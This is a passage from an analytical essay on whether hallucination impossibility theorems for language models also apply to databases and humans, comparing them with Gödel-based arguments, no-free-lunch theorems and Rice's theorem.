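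He derives this from pairs of sets that no program can reliably tell apart. One standard pair consists of the programs that print 1 and stop when run on their own text, and the programs that print 0 and stop. The question is whether a given program prints 1 when run on its own text. Suppose a computable system F is never wrong and never abstains on a program from either set. Then there is a program P that reads any program's text, runs F on the question about that program, and prints 0 if F answers "yes" and 1 otherwise. P always stops, so it prints 0 or 1 when run on its own text. It therefore belongs to one of the two sets, and F cannot abstain on it. If F answers "yes", P prints 0, and if F answers "no", P prints 1. F is wrong in both cases, so no such system exists.

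A person with enough time could answer every question in this set by running the program until it stops. But F must also reply about programs that never stop, and it has no sure way to tell in advance which ones those are. Imamura notes that a procedure can answer every question in such a pair of sets if it is allowed to run forever on some inputs.

This limit also applies to every computable system, including the database with a calculator and a chatbot that has learned to admit ignorance. Imamura adds that it disappears in areas where some program can settle every question. Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication, is one such area. A system could in principle answer every question there without error, although Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic among the problems that take far more time than current models have.

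### Whether a knowledge base escapes the theorem

Xu and colleagues exempt models with an external knowledge base from Theorem 3, but the theorem still covers a model with a fixed database, because the two together are one computable system. Suppose the database holds correct answers to the first 1,000 questions, and the model answers the rest. In the proof's construction, the ground truth matches those 1,000 answers but differs from the model's answer to the next question.

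Xu and colleagues apply this reasoning to groups of models. They write that a group of models working together "is essentially a single LLM" and therefore falls under Theorem 3. A model combined with a database is a single system in the same sense. Suzuki and colleagues hold more generally that any deterministic system is computable, whatever devices and data went into it.

The exemption does hold for a knowledge base that receives the right answers after the truth is fixed. The Oracle Escape Theorem in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* covers such a case. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers every question of some kind in one step, including questions no program can answer. The paper treats retrieval as an oracle, defines the truth as whatever the oracle returns, and proves that a model copying the oracle is never wrong.

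That follows directly from the definition, and it tells us little about real databases, which are finite and contain mistakes. Even a real oracle would not remove every limit, because Imamura proves his theorem at each level of a hierarchy of oracles. A system that could consult a device for the halting problem still could not answer every question in some harder set without an error.

Databases help language models, but more because of memory than computability. Guo and Li argue that retrieval reduces hallucination because the model no longer has to fit every fact into its parameters. In the counting argument, each bit that a larger disk adds can hold the answer to one more yes/no question.

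## Try the proof on a human being

Replacing the language model in the proof with a person is a more important test than replacing it with a database, because many readers of a theorem about what machines cannot do assume that a human would do better. Bowen Xu holds that people can't solve these problems either. Whether he is right depends partly on what human thinking is. One view is that only the finite number of answers a person gives in a lifetime matters, another is that thinking is a kind of computation, and a third is that no program could reproduce human thinking.

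### A lifetime of answers

A person who answered one question a second from birth, without sleeping, would answer about 2.5 billion by the age of 80, leaving infinitely many unanswered. If anything except the correct output counts as an error, she fails all of those, so the limit applies to her trivially and no diagonal argument is needed to show it.

A real chatbot, like a person, answers only a finite number of questions, because the company running it replaces it after a few years. Xu and colleagues avoid this limit by idealizing the model. They allow training to use any finite number of examples and take any finite time, and they describe the resulting models as "far more powerful and flexible" than real ones. If we give the model unlimited time, we should do the same for the person.

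The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that no machine can match a human mind. In 1983, the philosopher David Boyer objected that life is finite, so once Lucas or Fred Astaire is dead, a machine can represent everything he actually did. Lucas (2003) replies in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospective paper he first read at a conference in 1990, that it will be easy to outwit him when he is dead. He wants to know whether a computer could copy him while he is alive and can still do many different things.

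Boyer is right that a finite record fits in a lookup table, so anyone who thinks a person is no more than what she does in one lifetime must accept that a program could reproduce her. But the theorems of Xu and colleagues are about how a system would answer every possible question, including those nobody ever asks it, which is much closer to what Lucas has in mind.

### If human thinking is computable

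According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the view that the human mind is a computer is influential. If this view is correct, Theorem 3 applies to any person who meets its other conditions.

Most of the conditions are easy to arrange. The system must always finish, so we can give the person an hour for each question and count silence as an output. Chance may affect her answers, but the diagonal proof in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* already allows for probabilities.

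The awkward condition is that her state after j examples must depend only on those examples. People also learn from other things, but this usually doesn't affect the proof, because whatever she knew before the exam can count as part of her starting state. The proof fails, however, if she can find out the answer to the question she is being asked, for example by trying the handle when asked whether the back door is locked.

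The theorem therefore describes answering from memory, without checking anything. This limit doesn't separate people from language models, since a model with a search engine or a camera can also check some things before it answers.

### If it is not

Suppose that no program could reproduce the answers of a certain person, Maria. The diagonal theorems would still mostly apply to her, even though they are about computable systems.

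Suppose we ask Maria question 0 before she has seen any examples, and define the correct answer as something other than her reply. We then tell her the correct answer, ask her question 1, and do the same. If we continue this way, we define a set of correct answers under which she makes a mistake at every stage of her training. We don't need a program that can predict her replies.

Applied to Maria, the proof no longer guarantees that a program can compute the truth, since that program would have to reproduce her answers. The theorem as Xu and colleagues state it therefore doesn't cover her, but she still gives a wrong answer for some choice of truth. If only false statements count as errors, she can avoid error by declining to answer, as a lookup table can by returning a blank.

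Halting is different because whether a program stops doesn't depend on who is judging. If no program can reproduce Maria's thinking, Turing's proof doesn't rule out her judging correctly, for every program, whether it stops. So whether people are computable matters a great deal for the halting proofs but hardly at all for Theorem 3. Philosophers and logicians were arguing about whether people are computable long before language models existed.

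### Turing's reply and Lucas's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) discusses what it calls the mathematical objection to the idea that machines can think. An interrogator describes a machine to the one being questioned and asks whether the described machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question. If the two machines are related in a certain way, the one being questioned will either answer wrongly or never answer. The objection is that the human intellect has no such disability.

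Turing first replies that people have only asserted this about the human intellect, without proof. But he doesn't dismiss the objection on that basis. He grants that we feel superior when we catch a machine out, but gives two reasons not to make much of the feeling. We often give wrong answers ourselves, and each victory is over only one machine. For any given machine there might be a cleverer person, but there might also be a still cleverer machine. His first reason resembles the triviality objection, which also plays down a machine's failure by pointing out that people fail too.

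Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, thought that Gödel's theorem could supply the missing proof. A machine has a fixed number of operation types and starting assumptions, so we could write anything it does as a proof in a formal system, a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. For any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel's method gives a formula that amounts to "this formula has no proof in the system". If the system proved the formula, it could also prove that the formula has a proof, and so would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove the formula, which means the formula is true. The machine can't produce it as a truth, but a person who follows the argument can see that it is true.

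Lucas accepts that the machine fails on a niggling, even trivial, question. But he wants to show that minds and machines are different, not that minds are better, and he thinks one difference is enough for that. He compares the dispute to a game. A mechanist, someone who thinks the mind is a machine, names a particular machine, and Lucas finds a formula that it can't prove. The mechanist can add this formula to the machine, but the new machine has another formula that it can't prove. This is true even of a machine that keeps adding such formulas by a rule.

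As in Theorem 3, each machine has its own failure. Whiteley (1962) replied in *Minds, Machines and Godel* that an apparent "logical conjuring-trick" can't settle the matter, although he didn't claim that mechanism is true. His best-known example applies the trick to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, because he is also denying that he can consistently assert it. A consistent Lucas therefore never asserts it, which makes it true, and everyone else can assert it without difficulty.

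The parallel is imperfect because Gödel's formula is a statement about whole numbers that mentions no speaker, while Whiteley's sentence depends on what it means for a person to assert something. Still, Lucas is unable to state a truth that others can, and nobody would conclude from this that he is a machine.

### Knowing that you are consistent

Lucas himself discusses a bigger problem. Gödel's reasoning shows that if the system is consistent, its formula is true. The machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that the formula is true, someone has to know that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If a person is a machine, the system whose consistency she has to know is her own reasoning.

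The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. An inconsistent system can prove every formula, so Gödel's method would not give Lucas a formula that the system cannot prove.

Lucas answers that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. He says that when we notice we have contradicted ourselves, we withdraw one of the statements, and that we aren't willing to assert just anything. He compares our contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions. Turing had already separated errors of functioning, in which a part fails, from errors of conclusion, in which a working machine types something false. The hallucination theorems are about errors of conclusion, since nothing in the model has broken. Lucas would need a reason to treat human mistakes differently, because people also reach false conclusions when nothing is wrong with their brains.

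His other answer is that we don't need a formal proof. Gödel showed that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, but a person may have good informal reasons to believe that she is consistent. In his retrospect, Lucas adds that the mechanist can supply the premise. If someone claims that a machine is a model of the mind, we can ask him whether the machine is consistent, and if he can't vouch for its consistency, we needn't take the claim seriously.

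These answers make it reasonable to believe that we are consistent, but a reasonable belief can be false. Lucas gives the example of naive set theory, the natural idea that any description picks out a set, which turned out to contain a contradiction. A program can also accept the mechanist's word that system S is consistent. With that as a new axiom, it can use the conditional to prove the formula for S. Lucas would reply that the program is now a different machine with a different unprovable formula, whereas a conscious being can reflect on itself without becoming something else. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem. Lucas concedes that at this point his thesis is more a matter of conceptual analysis than mathematical discovery.

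In 1967 Paul Benacerraf proposed that the mechanist should refuse to say which machine the mind is. Without a particular machine, Lucas can't construct a particular formula. Lucas calls this a confession of defeat. He thinks mechanism has no content unless the mechanist specifies a machine, and that the argument works against every consistent machine anyway. But we could be machines even if we can never find out which ones, and Benacerraf concluded that Gödel's theorem leaves this possibility open.

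The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). His new version in 1994 assumes that we know our own reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not we are machines, so the contradiction can't show that we aren't.

None of these replies proves that human thinking is computable, so a critic who applies the halting proofs to people in the strict sense is assuming something that nobody has proved. The weaker point that people also get such questions wrong doesn't need this assumption, since programmers often write programs that they expect to stop but that run forever.

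### A sentence that you cannot generate

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* illustrates its diagonal theorem with a paradoxical request to a model: "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating." Any sentence the model produces is one it can generate, so that sentence doesn't meet the request. The paper counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task.

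A person given the same request would also fail. If Maria says a sentence, she was capable of saying it, and if she says nothing, she fails by the same rule. She fails either way because no speaker can do what they can't do, regardless of how she learned English or whether a program could imitate her.

The request is also a poor illustration of the theorem. The truth defined in the theorem rules out only one answer to each question, so a model with different probabilities could do well on the same question, whereas no one who receives the request can answer it correctly. There may well be a sentence that Maria can't say, such as one that takes 200 years to pronounce, but she can't produce it. She could honestly reply "I can't do that", which is true and so isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense, although the paper treats any refusal as a failure.

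### A program that someone else can vouch for

A newer theorem gives people an advantage over machines without requiring them to know their own consistency. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have three properties at once:

- **Accurate:** the system never gives a wrong answer, although it may abstain.
- **Trusted:** some group of people assumes that the system is accurate. Their reasons may be good or bad.
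- **Human-level:** whenever a human can prove a solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Their main example is the problem of deciding whether a program always stops. Let A be a system that reads a program and outputs "well-behaved" if it concludes that the program always stops, "not well-behaved" if it concludes that the program doesn't, or "don't know". Assume for simplicity that A itself always finishes. We can write a program G that runs A on G's own text. If A outputs "well-behaved", G loops forever. If A outputs anything else, G stops immediately.

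An accurate A can't output "well-behaved" for G, because G would then run forever and A would be wrong. So G stops, and "well-behaved" correctly describes it. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this argument to prove that G stops, but A can never output "well-behaved" for G.

A real system might run forever or pick its answers at random, so G can't always run it and wait for a reply. So in the full proof, Panigrahy and Sharan give G two inputs, a program and a step-by-step record of a run of A, called a trace. G first checks in finite time whether the trace is valid. If it is valid and ends with A outputting "well-behaved" for that program, G runs the program. Otherwise, G stops. If A is accurate, both steps always finish, so G does too.

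They then show that A can't certify G. Suppose some valid trace ended with A certifying G, and G received itself and that trace as inputs. G would have to stop, because A is accurate, and its output would have to be its own output with "Not" in front. No output can satisfy this. Panigrahy and Sharan state this lemma without requiring A to be accurate, which makes it false. A system that outputs "well-behaved" for every program certifies G, which then calls itself forever and never produces an output. The theorem still holds because it only covers accurate systems.

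### Replace the human, then replace the machine

Solving the problem that A can't solve doesn't require a human. Let B be a program that stores the text of G. If its input matches that text, B outputs "well-behaved", and otherwise it outputs "don't know". If A is accurate, B is accurate too, and it solves the problem. B doesn't need insight or consciousness, because its programmer has done the reasoning in advance.

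B also has a program like G that it can't certify. This program gives its own text to B, B outputs "don't know", and the program stops. A could establish this by running the program. So each machine can certify a program that the other can't, just as Whiteley can assert a sentence that Lucas can't.

Panigrahy and Sharan anticipate part of this in the version they published at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing. They consider an improved system A′ that learns to handle G, and point out that A′ has its own version of G. So no single system solves every such problem, but a program can do the human's part in any particular case. The advantage therefore comes from being outside A and assuming that A is accurate.

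The machine is just as easy to replace. Suppose Tom has a lamp that is off, and at noon he asks Maria whether it will be off at 12:01. If she answers "yes", he turns it on. If she gives any other reply, he leaves it off. Both "yes" and "no" would therefore be false. If Maria never makes false claims, she has to reply "I don't know", and the lamp stays off. Her sister, who trusts her never to make false claims, can predict this with certainty.

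By the reasoning of Panigrahy and Sharan, an accurate and trusted Maria is therefore not a human-level reasoner. Their theorem doesn't formally cover her, because it requires a system that a program can run, but the lamp creates the same problem without a program. Maria may work out privately that the lamp will stay off as long as she doesn't say so, so the limit is on what she can truthfully answer, not on what she can know. A machine could be in the same position, since the proof depends only on the machine's final output.

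Panigrahy and Sharan prove a version of this result with a time limit. For any number of steps T, they construct a program that will still be running after T steps. An accurate system that takes fewer than about T steps must output "don't know" when asked whether the program stops within T steps, while someone who trusts the system can prove the answer in a few lines. This version doesn't need an infinite list of questions or unlimited time, so it applies to systems that answer only a finite number of questions.

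Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding. A system fails if some human can provably solve even one problem that it can't. No individual human meets this standard either, since no one can solve every problem that other mathematicians can. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that humans are better reasoners in general. They describe human reasoning as limited and error-prone, and note that a system that falls short of their standard could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

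### Human control as a remedy

Xu and colleagues conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids, such as knowledge bases, hand-written restrictions and human control. They expect these aids to help models overcome the limits in their theorems, for the same reason that they exempt databases.

The recommendation is sensible, but putting a person in control doesn't remove the limit. If people are computable, a model and its supervisor count as a single system, just as a group of models does, and the pair gets some truth wrong. If people aren't computable, we can question the pair as we questioned Maria and construct a truth that it gets wrong, although perhaps no program can compute that truth.

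Xu and colleagues also write that a problem may be intellectually simple for humans but computationally hard for language models, and vice versa. This mixes up two kinds of difficulty. Listing all strings of a given length is slow for anyone. Finding a string's fifth character is quick, yet the models in their experiments often got it wrong. A supervisor could easily correct those mistakes, but Theorem 3 is not why the models make them.

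Another reason they give for human control is that safety-critical decisions often require understanding, empathy and ethical judgement, which they consider very difficult, if not impossible, to compute. They may be right, but their theorems don't support this claim. The theorems concern questions with exactly one correct answer, and many ethical decisions don't have one.

A better reason for human control is that a person can check the output. The lawyer who used ChatGPT to draft a brief was in control of it, and the invented cases still reached the court. Searching for the cases in a legal database, rather than only reading the draft, would have shown that they didn't exist. A program connected to that database could have done the same.

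How much a human supervisor helps depends on how often she catches errors. Suppose a model gets 5 answers in 100 wrong and she catches 4 of them. One wrong answer remains, and the other 4 are withheld unless she can correct them. She may also reject some correct answers. If she learned her facts from the same unreliable sources as the model, she may miss most of its errors. Impossibility theorems don't give the rates at which she catches errors or rejects correct answers, so anyone who relies on human supervision has to measure them.

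### What a fair comparison has to count

Turing's remark that we too often give wrong answers ourselves is about how often people err. To compare people's error rate with a model's, researchers have to ask both the same factual questions under the same conditions. If the model can use a search engine, the people should have one too.

A fair comparison between a person and a model also has to count wrong answers and withheld answers separately. Suppose a person answers 40 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 10 wrong and leaves 50 blank, while a model gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The model gives more correct answers, but it also makes four times as many false statements. Of the questions they answer, the person gets 20 per cent wrong and the model 40 per cent. Counting false statements isn't enough on its own either, because a person who leaves every question blank makes none but gives no useful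 answers.

The choice of people also matters, because a cardiologist and a randomly chosen adult will differ in how many medical questions they get wrong and how many they leave blank. The relevant error rate is that of whoever the patient would otherwise ask, whether a cardiologist or a friend.

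## Compare the dispute over no-free-lunch theorems

Machine-learning researchers had a similar dispute in the 1990s over the no-free-lunch theorems, which put the same limit on every method of learning. David Wolpert published one about learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, one about search in 1997.

The learning theorem concerns a learner that sees the correct answers to some questions and must then answer others. For yes/no questions, it amounts to this:

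(1/N) × Σ<sub>f</sub> error(A, f) = 1/2

The sum runs over the N possible truths f that agree with the training answers, all weighted equally. The term error(A, f) is the share of unseen questions that learner A gets wrong if f is the truth. The result is 1/2 for every learner A, because on any unseen question half of these truths have the answer "yes" and half have "no", so either reply is wrong under half of them.

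The search theorem concerns an algorithm that looks for a low value of some function f by trying one input after another. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, states it as

Σ<sub>f</sub> E(Φ | f, m, A) = the same number for every A

Here m is the number of inputs tried, Φ is a score for the values found, and E(Φ | f, m, A) is algorithm A's expected score on f. An algorithm that always moves towards lower values therefore has the same total as one that always moves towards higher values, even when the goal is a low value. Only inputs that the algorithm hasn't tried before count, just as only unseen questions count in the learning theorem.

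### Four questions, two of them already answered

Suppose a quiz has four yes/no questions, and the training data give the answer "yes" to questions 1 and 2. The correct answers to questions 3 and 4 could be any of four combinations. A neural network continues the pattern and answers "yes" to both. A person suspects that the quiz has equal numbers of each answer, and answers "no" to both. A third learner tosses a coin. The table gives the number of errors each makes on the two unseen questions.

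| Correct answers to questions 3 and 4 | Network: yes, yes | Person: no, no | Coin, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| no, no | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

Averaged over the possible truths, every learner makes one error on the two unseen questions. A learner can do better than this under some truths, but only by doing worse under others.

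Getting the correct answer after each reply doesn't help. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three mornings there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting from the previous days. Every rule gets all three mornings right in exactly one history and all three wrong in exactly one other. In three of the remaining histories it makes one error, and in the other three it makes two.

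Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that the theorems don't apply to informal reasoning, perhaps including everyday human reasoning, because they cover only fixed rules that take data to conclusions. But in the table, any pair of answers averages one error, however the person arrived at them, as long as she would have given the same answers whichever of the four possible truths held. She can do better on average only if she can find out something about questions 3 and 4 themselves, which is also how a person gets around the diagonal argument.

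The tie between learners depends on requiring every learner to answer. If blanks don't count as errors, a learner that leaves both questions blank makes no errors and beats the coin. If they do count, the same learner makes two errors whatever the true answers are and loses to the coin. Wolpert notes that the theorem needs conditions on how errors are counted, and that "free lunches" appear when those conditions fail.

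### What a tie between all learners is worth

Wolpert originally concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. His best-known example compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, tests each method on examples held back from training and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one that makes the most. By the theorem, each beats the other under equally many possible truths, if we weight the wins by their size. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation.

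This invites an objection similar to the triviality objection. A limit on every learner gives no reason to choose one over another, even a neural network over a coin flip. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Rao and colleagues argued in 1995 that the theorem reduces to a trivial statement. If both answers to an unseen question are equally likely whatever we have seen, any guess is wrong half the time, and learning is impossible by assumption.

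Kambhampati objected that the hallucination proof applies to any computer, while Rao and colleagues objected to which truths a no-free-lunch theorem counts. Most of the later dispute over no-free-lunch theorems has also been about which truths to count.

### Which truths come up

Wolpert's more general formula lets truths have different probabilities. A learner's expected number of errors is the sum of its errors under each truth, weighted by that truth's probability. Suppose "yes, yes" has a probability of 0.7 in the table and the other three rows have 0.1 each. The network now averages 0.4 errors, the coin still averages 1, and the person averages 1.6.

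Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real problems are very unlike random draws from all possible truths. They measure this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Random data almost never have a short description. The chance that a random string can be output by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string is at most 2<sup>−19</sup>, or about one in 500,000. By contrast, real data often have much shorter descriptions. A network that predicts the labels in a data set well can be used to compress them, because a file then needs to record only the network and the information its predictions leave out. In this way, Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of most of the tables they tried, and of two standard image collections, to well below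 their plain length.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences that a short formula can generate, and networks with random, untrained parameters had a similar bias. Networks designed for images even learned from tables of airline delays rearranged into pictures.

They need both halves of this evidence because, as Wolpert points out, showing that some truths are likelier than others doesn't favour any particular learner. The learner's preferences also have to match the truths that come up. If "no, no" were the likely row in the table, the person would win. A gap remains because Goldblum and colleagues tested data sets that people had already collected. Expecting future problems to be equally simple means reasoning from past cases to new ones, which David Hume questioned in the eighteenth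 century. Wolpert regards a preference for short programs as one more assumption about which truths are likely.

For some questions, though, the uniform assumption is close to right. Examples include the ISBNs and identity numbers in Guo and Li's experiments, because knowing one such number tells you almost nothing about another. If a fact has p equally likely values and the learner has never seen it, every learner gets it wrong with probability (p − 1)/p. For a stranger's birthday, that probability is 364/365, ignoring leap years. Here the theorem shows that a better learning method won't help, although looking up the birthday will.

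### Guarantees relative to a set of rules

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply to Wolpert that it is a mistake to ask which distribution of truths governs the world, and they see no reason to accept that one exists. In their view, many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that the user considers plausible. We can then ask whether a method makes good use of that set.

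One such method picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If the set contains K rules and there are n examples drawn independently from the same source as the later questions, the method's expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most

√(ln K / 2n)

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the bound on the gap between the method and the best rule is about 1.9 percentage points. With a million rules it rises only to 2.6. The guarantee holds for every truth, and this is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. When the truth is random, even the best of the 1,000 rules is usually wrong about half the time, so the method is only guaranteed to come within 1.9 points of a useless rule.

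Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the opposite method, which picks the rule that makes the most errors on the examples, ends up just as close to the worst rule in the set. Together, the two bounds imply that with 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the sensible method is never more than about 3.7 percentage points less accurate than the opposite one. It can be nearly 100 points more accurate if the set contains both a rule that is always right and one that is always wrong.

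Wolpert disputes what such guarantees show. They usually cover errors on all questions, including those in the training data, and assume that the truth is fixed and the training data is random. A user, however, knows the data and not the truth. Wolpert argues that converting one kind of result into the other requires an assumption about the truths. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that, in practice, error on all questions is often nearly the same as error on questions outside the training data. Wolpert acknowledges that his theorems compare only averages. One method could beat another by a large margin under a few truths and never lose by as much under any, and he speculates that this might one day justify cross-validation.

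Both sides accept that the user's set of rules needs its own justification. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that a method can be justified relative to a set of rules, but that no set has an absolute justification.

### The part of the theorem that everyone accepts

Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that needs no averaging. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. So no learner is best everywhere, and every learner favors some conclusions over others by design. The claim that a learning method is free of assumptions is therefore false, even though the theorem applies equally to competing methods.

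The theorem's finite form also gives numbers. Take a set of questions with p possible answers each, and let the training examples cover at most half of them. If every combination of answers is equally likely, the learner is wrong on an unseen question with probability (p − 1)/p. Its average error rate over the whole set is therefore at least

(p − 1)/(2p)

This lower bound is 1/4 for yes/no questions. Since the learner's average error rate over all truths is at least this high, its error rate must be at least this high for some particular truth, which the proof doesn't need to construct.

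*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* uses this theorem in an appendix to prove that the training data must grow exponentially with the length of the questions. The answers there are strings of text, so p can be arbitrarily large and (p − 1)/(2p) approaches one half. The bound can even exceed one half, because random examples repeat and leave more than half of the questions unseen. If the questions are strings of up to 20 characters from 26 letters and a space, all equally likely, the bound holds for up to about 2.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> examples. Suzuki and his colleagues also calculate that, in their worst case, at least one training set in three leaves the system with an error rate of 25 per cent or more.

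They conclude that any proof of success with a realistic amount of data must assume something about natural language. This is a fair measure of the theorem's worth, since it applies to every learner and still rules out proofs that make no such assumption.

### All truths or one hostile truth

The hallucination proofs of Xu and colleagues resemble the finite form more than the averaged one.

| | Averaged no-free-lunch theorem | Finite worst-case form | Xu and colleagues, Theorem 3 |
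|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | All truths, equally weighted | One truth chosen against the learner | One truth chosen against the model |
| Questions | Finitely many | A finite set | Infinitely many |
| Must the learner be computable? | No | No | Yes |
| Guaranteed errors | Half of the unseen yes/no questions, on average | An error rate of at least (p − 1)/(2p), if the examples cover at most half of the questions | At least one error at every stage, with no stated rate |
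| Can another learner get this truth right? | Does not arise | Yes | Yes |

The diagonal argument appeared in this literature long before language models did. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, separates theorems that average over situations from "absolute" ones, and quotes Hilary Putnam as an example of the second group. In 1963 Putnam considered a machine that sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. The machine is always wrong on the sequence in which each digit is the opposite of its prediction. If the machine first predicts 0 and then always predicts that the last digit will repeat, that sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, which a very simple program can predict perfectly. We can improve the machine by having it predict this sequence for as long as the digits fit and return to its original rule when they don't. The improved machine learns everything the old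 one could and this sequence too, but another sequence defeats it in the same way. Putnam concluded that there can't be a cleverest learning machine.

Belot shows that hostile sequences are common among all possible sequences. If a machine eventually predicts every digit correctly, we can rebuild the whole sequence from the machine and the digits up to its last mistake. There are only as many finite strings of digits as there are whole numbers, but Cantor's argument shows that there are more infinite sequences than that, so the machine fails on all but a comparatively tiny collection of them. This counting argument no longer works if both the machine and the sequence must be computable, but Belot reaches a similar conclusion with a more technical measure of size.

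Both kinds of theorem therefore let the truth be arbitrary, and Goldblum and colleagues' reply applies to both. Failing on most possible truths matters little if the truths that people ask about are unusually orderly. For the hallucination proofs, whether people ask about the truth used in the proof is a better question than whether the proof also covers databases and people. A proof that covers every system can still matter if people ask about its truth, and even a proof about transformers alone would matter little if they never did. The reply doesn't work against the halting proofs, because nobody chose their truth to defeat a particular system.

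### Choosing between two models

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) applies this reasoning to hallucination. It starts with a set of true sentences that is unknown to the learner. A model produces sentences at random, and its hallucination rate is the probability that a sentence it produces is outside the set. The learner sees only true sentences and must choose a model from a fixed class, such as all the versions of one transformer with different parameters.

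Their simplest example has two models in the class. Suppose one writes only about rivers and the other only about mountains. The training sentences are all about birds, so they give the learner no reason to prefer either model. If the learner tends to pick the river model, we declare every river sentence false and every mountain sentence true. The learner then hallucinates all the time, although the mountain model never would have.

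Wu and colleagues admit that this example is pathological, because the training data have nothing to do with either model. Their Theorem 1 fixes this by making half of the training sentences about rivers and half about mountains. Every possible sentence about one subject is true. Only a tiny fraction of those about the other are true, but there are still so many that the learner is unlikely to see the same one twice. The learner therefore sees new true sentences about both subjects and can't tell which subject is safe. For any learning rule and any number of examples, the set of true sentences can be chosen so that the learner picks the wrong model more than a third of the time, and that model hallucinates 100 per cent of the time.

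This result belongs with the no-free-lunch theorems, a parallel Wu and colleagues draw themselves. The proof doesn't rely on computability. It shows that the learner fails on some truth by considering two kinds of world together, as the finite form of the no-free-lunch theorem considers all truths together. It also passes the substitution test, since a librarian who must recommend one of two encyclopedias after seeing a list of true sentences is in the same position as the learner. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the theorem doesn't require the model to be calibrated, unlike an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala.

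The theorem does not cover a learner that may produce any model, including one outside the class, because that learner can repeat its training sentences at random and never hallucinate. Wu and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory, since such a model never produces anything new. To allow a more useful learner, they assume it knows that the set of true sentences belongs to a certain collection of sets with finite VC-dimension d, where d is the largest number of sentences that the sets in the collection can divide into true and false in every possible way. The learner can then discard every set that leaves out a training sentence, and choose the most informative model that rarely produces sentences outside any of the remaining sets.

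Wu and colleagues prove that this method keeps the hallucination rate below any target ε, using a number of examples roughly proportional to d/ε. The resulting model is also at least as informative as the source of the training data, by whatever measure the user picks. For some collections, no method works with substantially fewer examples. Someone still has to supply the right collection, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that the method is computationally efficient.

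## Compare the dispute over Rice's theorem

Programmers have worked for more than seventy years under a limit as general as the ones on hallucination. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what they compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. What a program computes is the output it gives for each input, or its failure to give one. The theorem therefore covers whether a program outputs twice its input, but not whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which is a property of its text that another program can check by counting.

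### From halting to every other property

Suppose someone claims to have a checker C that reads any program and always reports correctly whether it doubles every number. We have another program P and an input x, and we want to know whether P ever stops on x. We write a small program T that does two things with any number n:

1. Run P on x and throw away the result.
2. Output 2n.

If P stops on x, T always reaches its second step, so it doubles every number. If P runs forever on x, T never outputs anything, so it isn't a doubling program. C's report on T therefore shows whether P stops on x. A program could solve the halting problem by writing out T for any P and x and passing the text to C, without running T. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, so C doesn't exist.

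The proof extends from doubling to every non-trivial property. If a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, we replace the second step with a program that has it. If the silent program has the property, as with "never outputs a number above 100", we use a program that lacks it as the second step and interpret C's report the opposite way.

C could be a commercial product, a language model or a person. If a code reviewer must approve or reject every program and her judgements are computable, she is wrong about some programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that no reviewer can settle today. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Running it for a million steps turns up nothing wrong, but the safe stays closed forever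 if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

### How engineers check programs anyway

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always gives a verdict and is never wrong. Engineers build useful checkers by dropping one of these requirements. Rice remarked that "special methods for particular functions" would of course exist.

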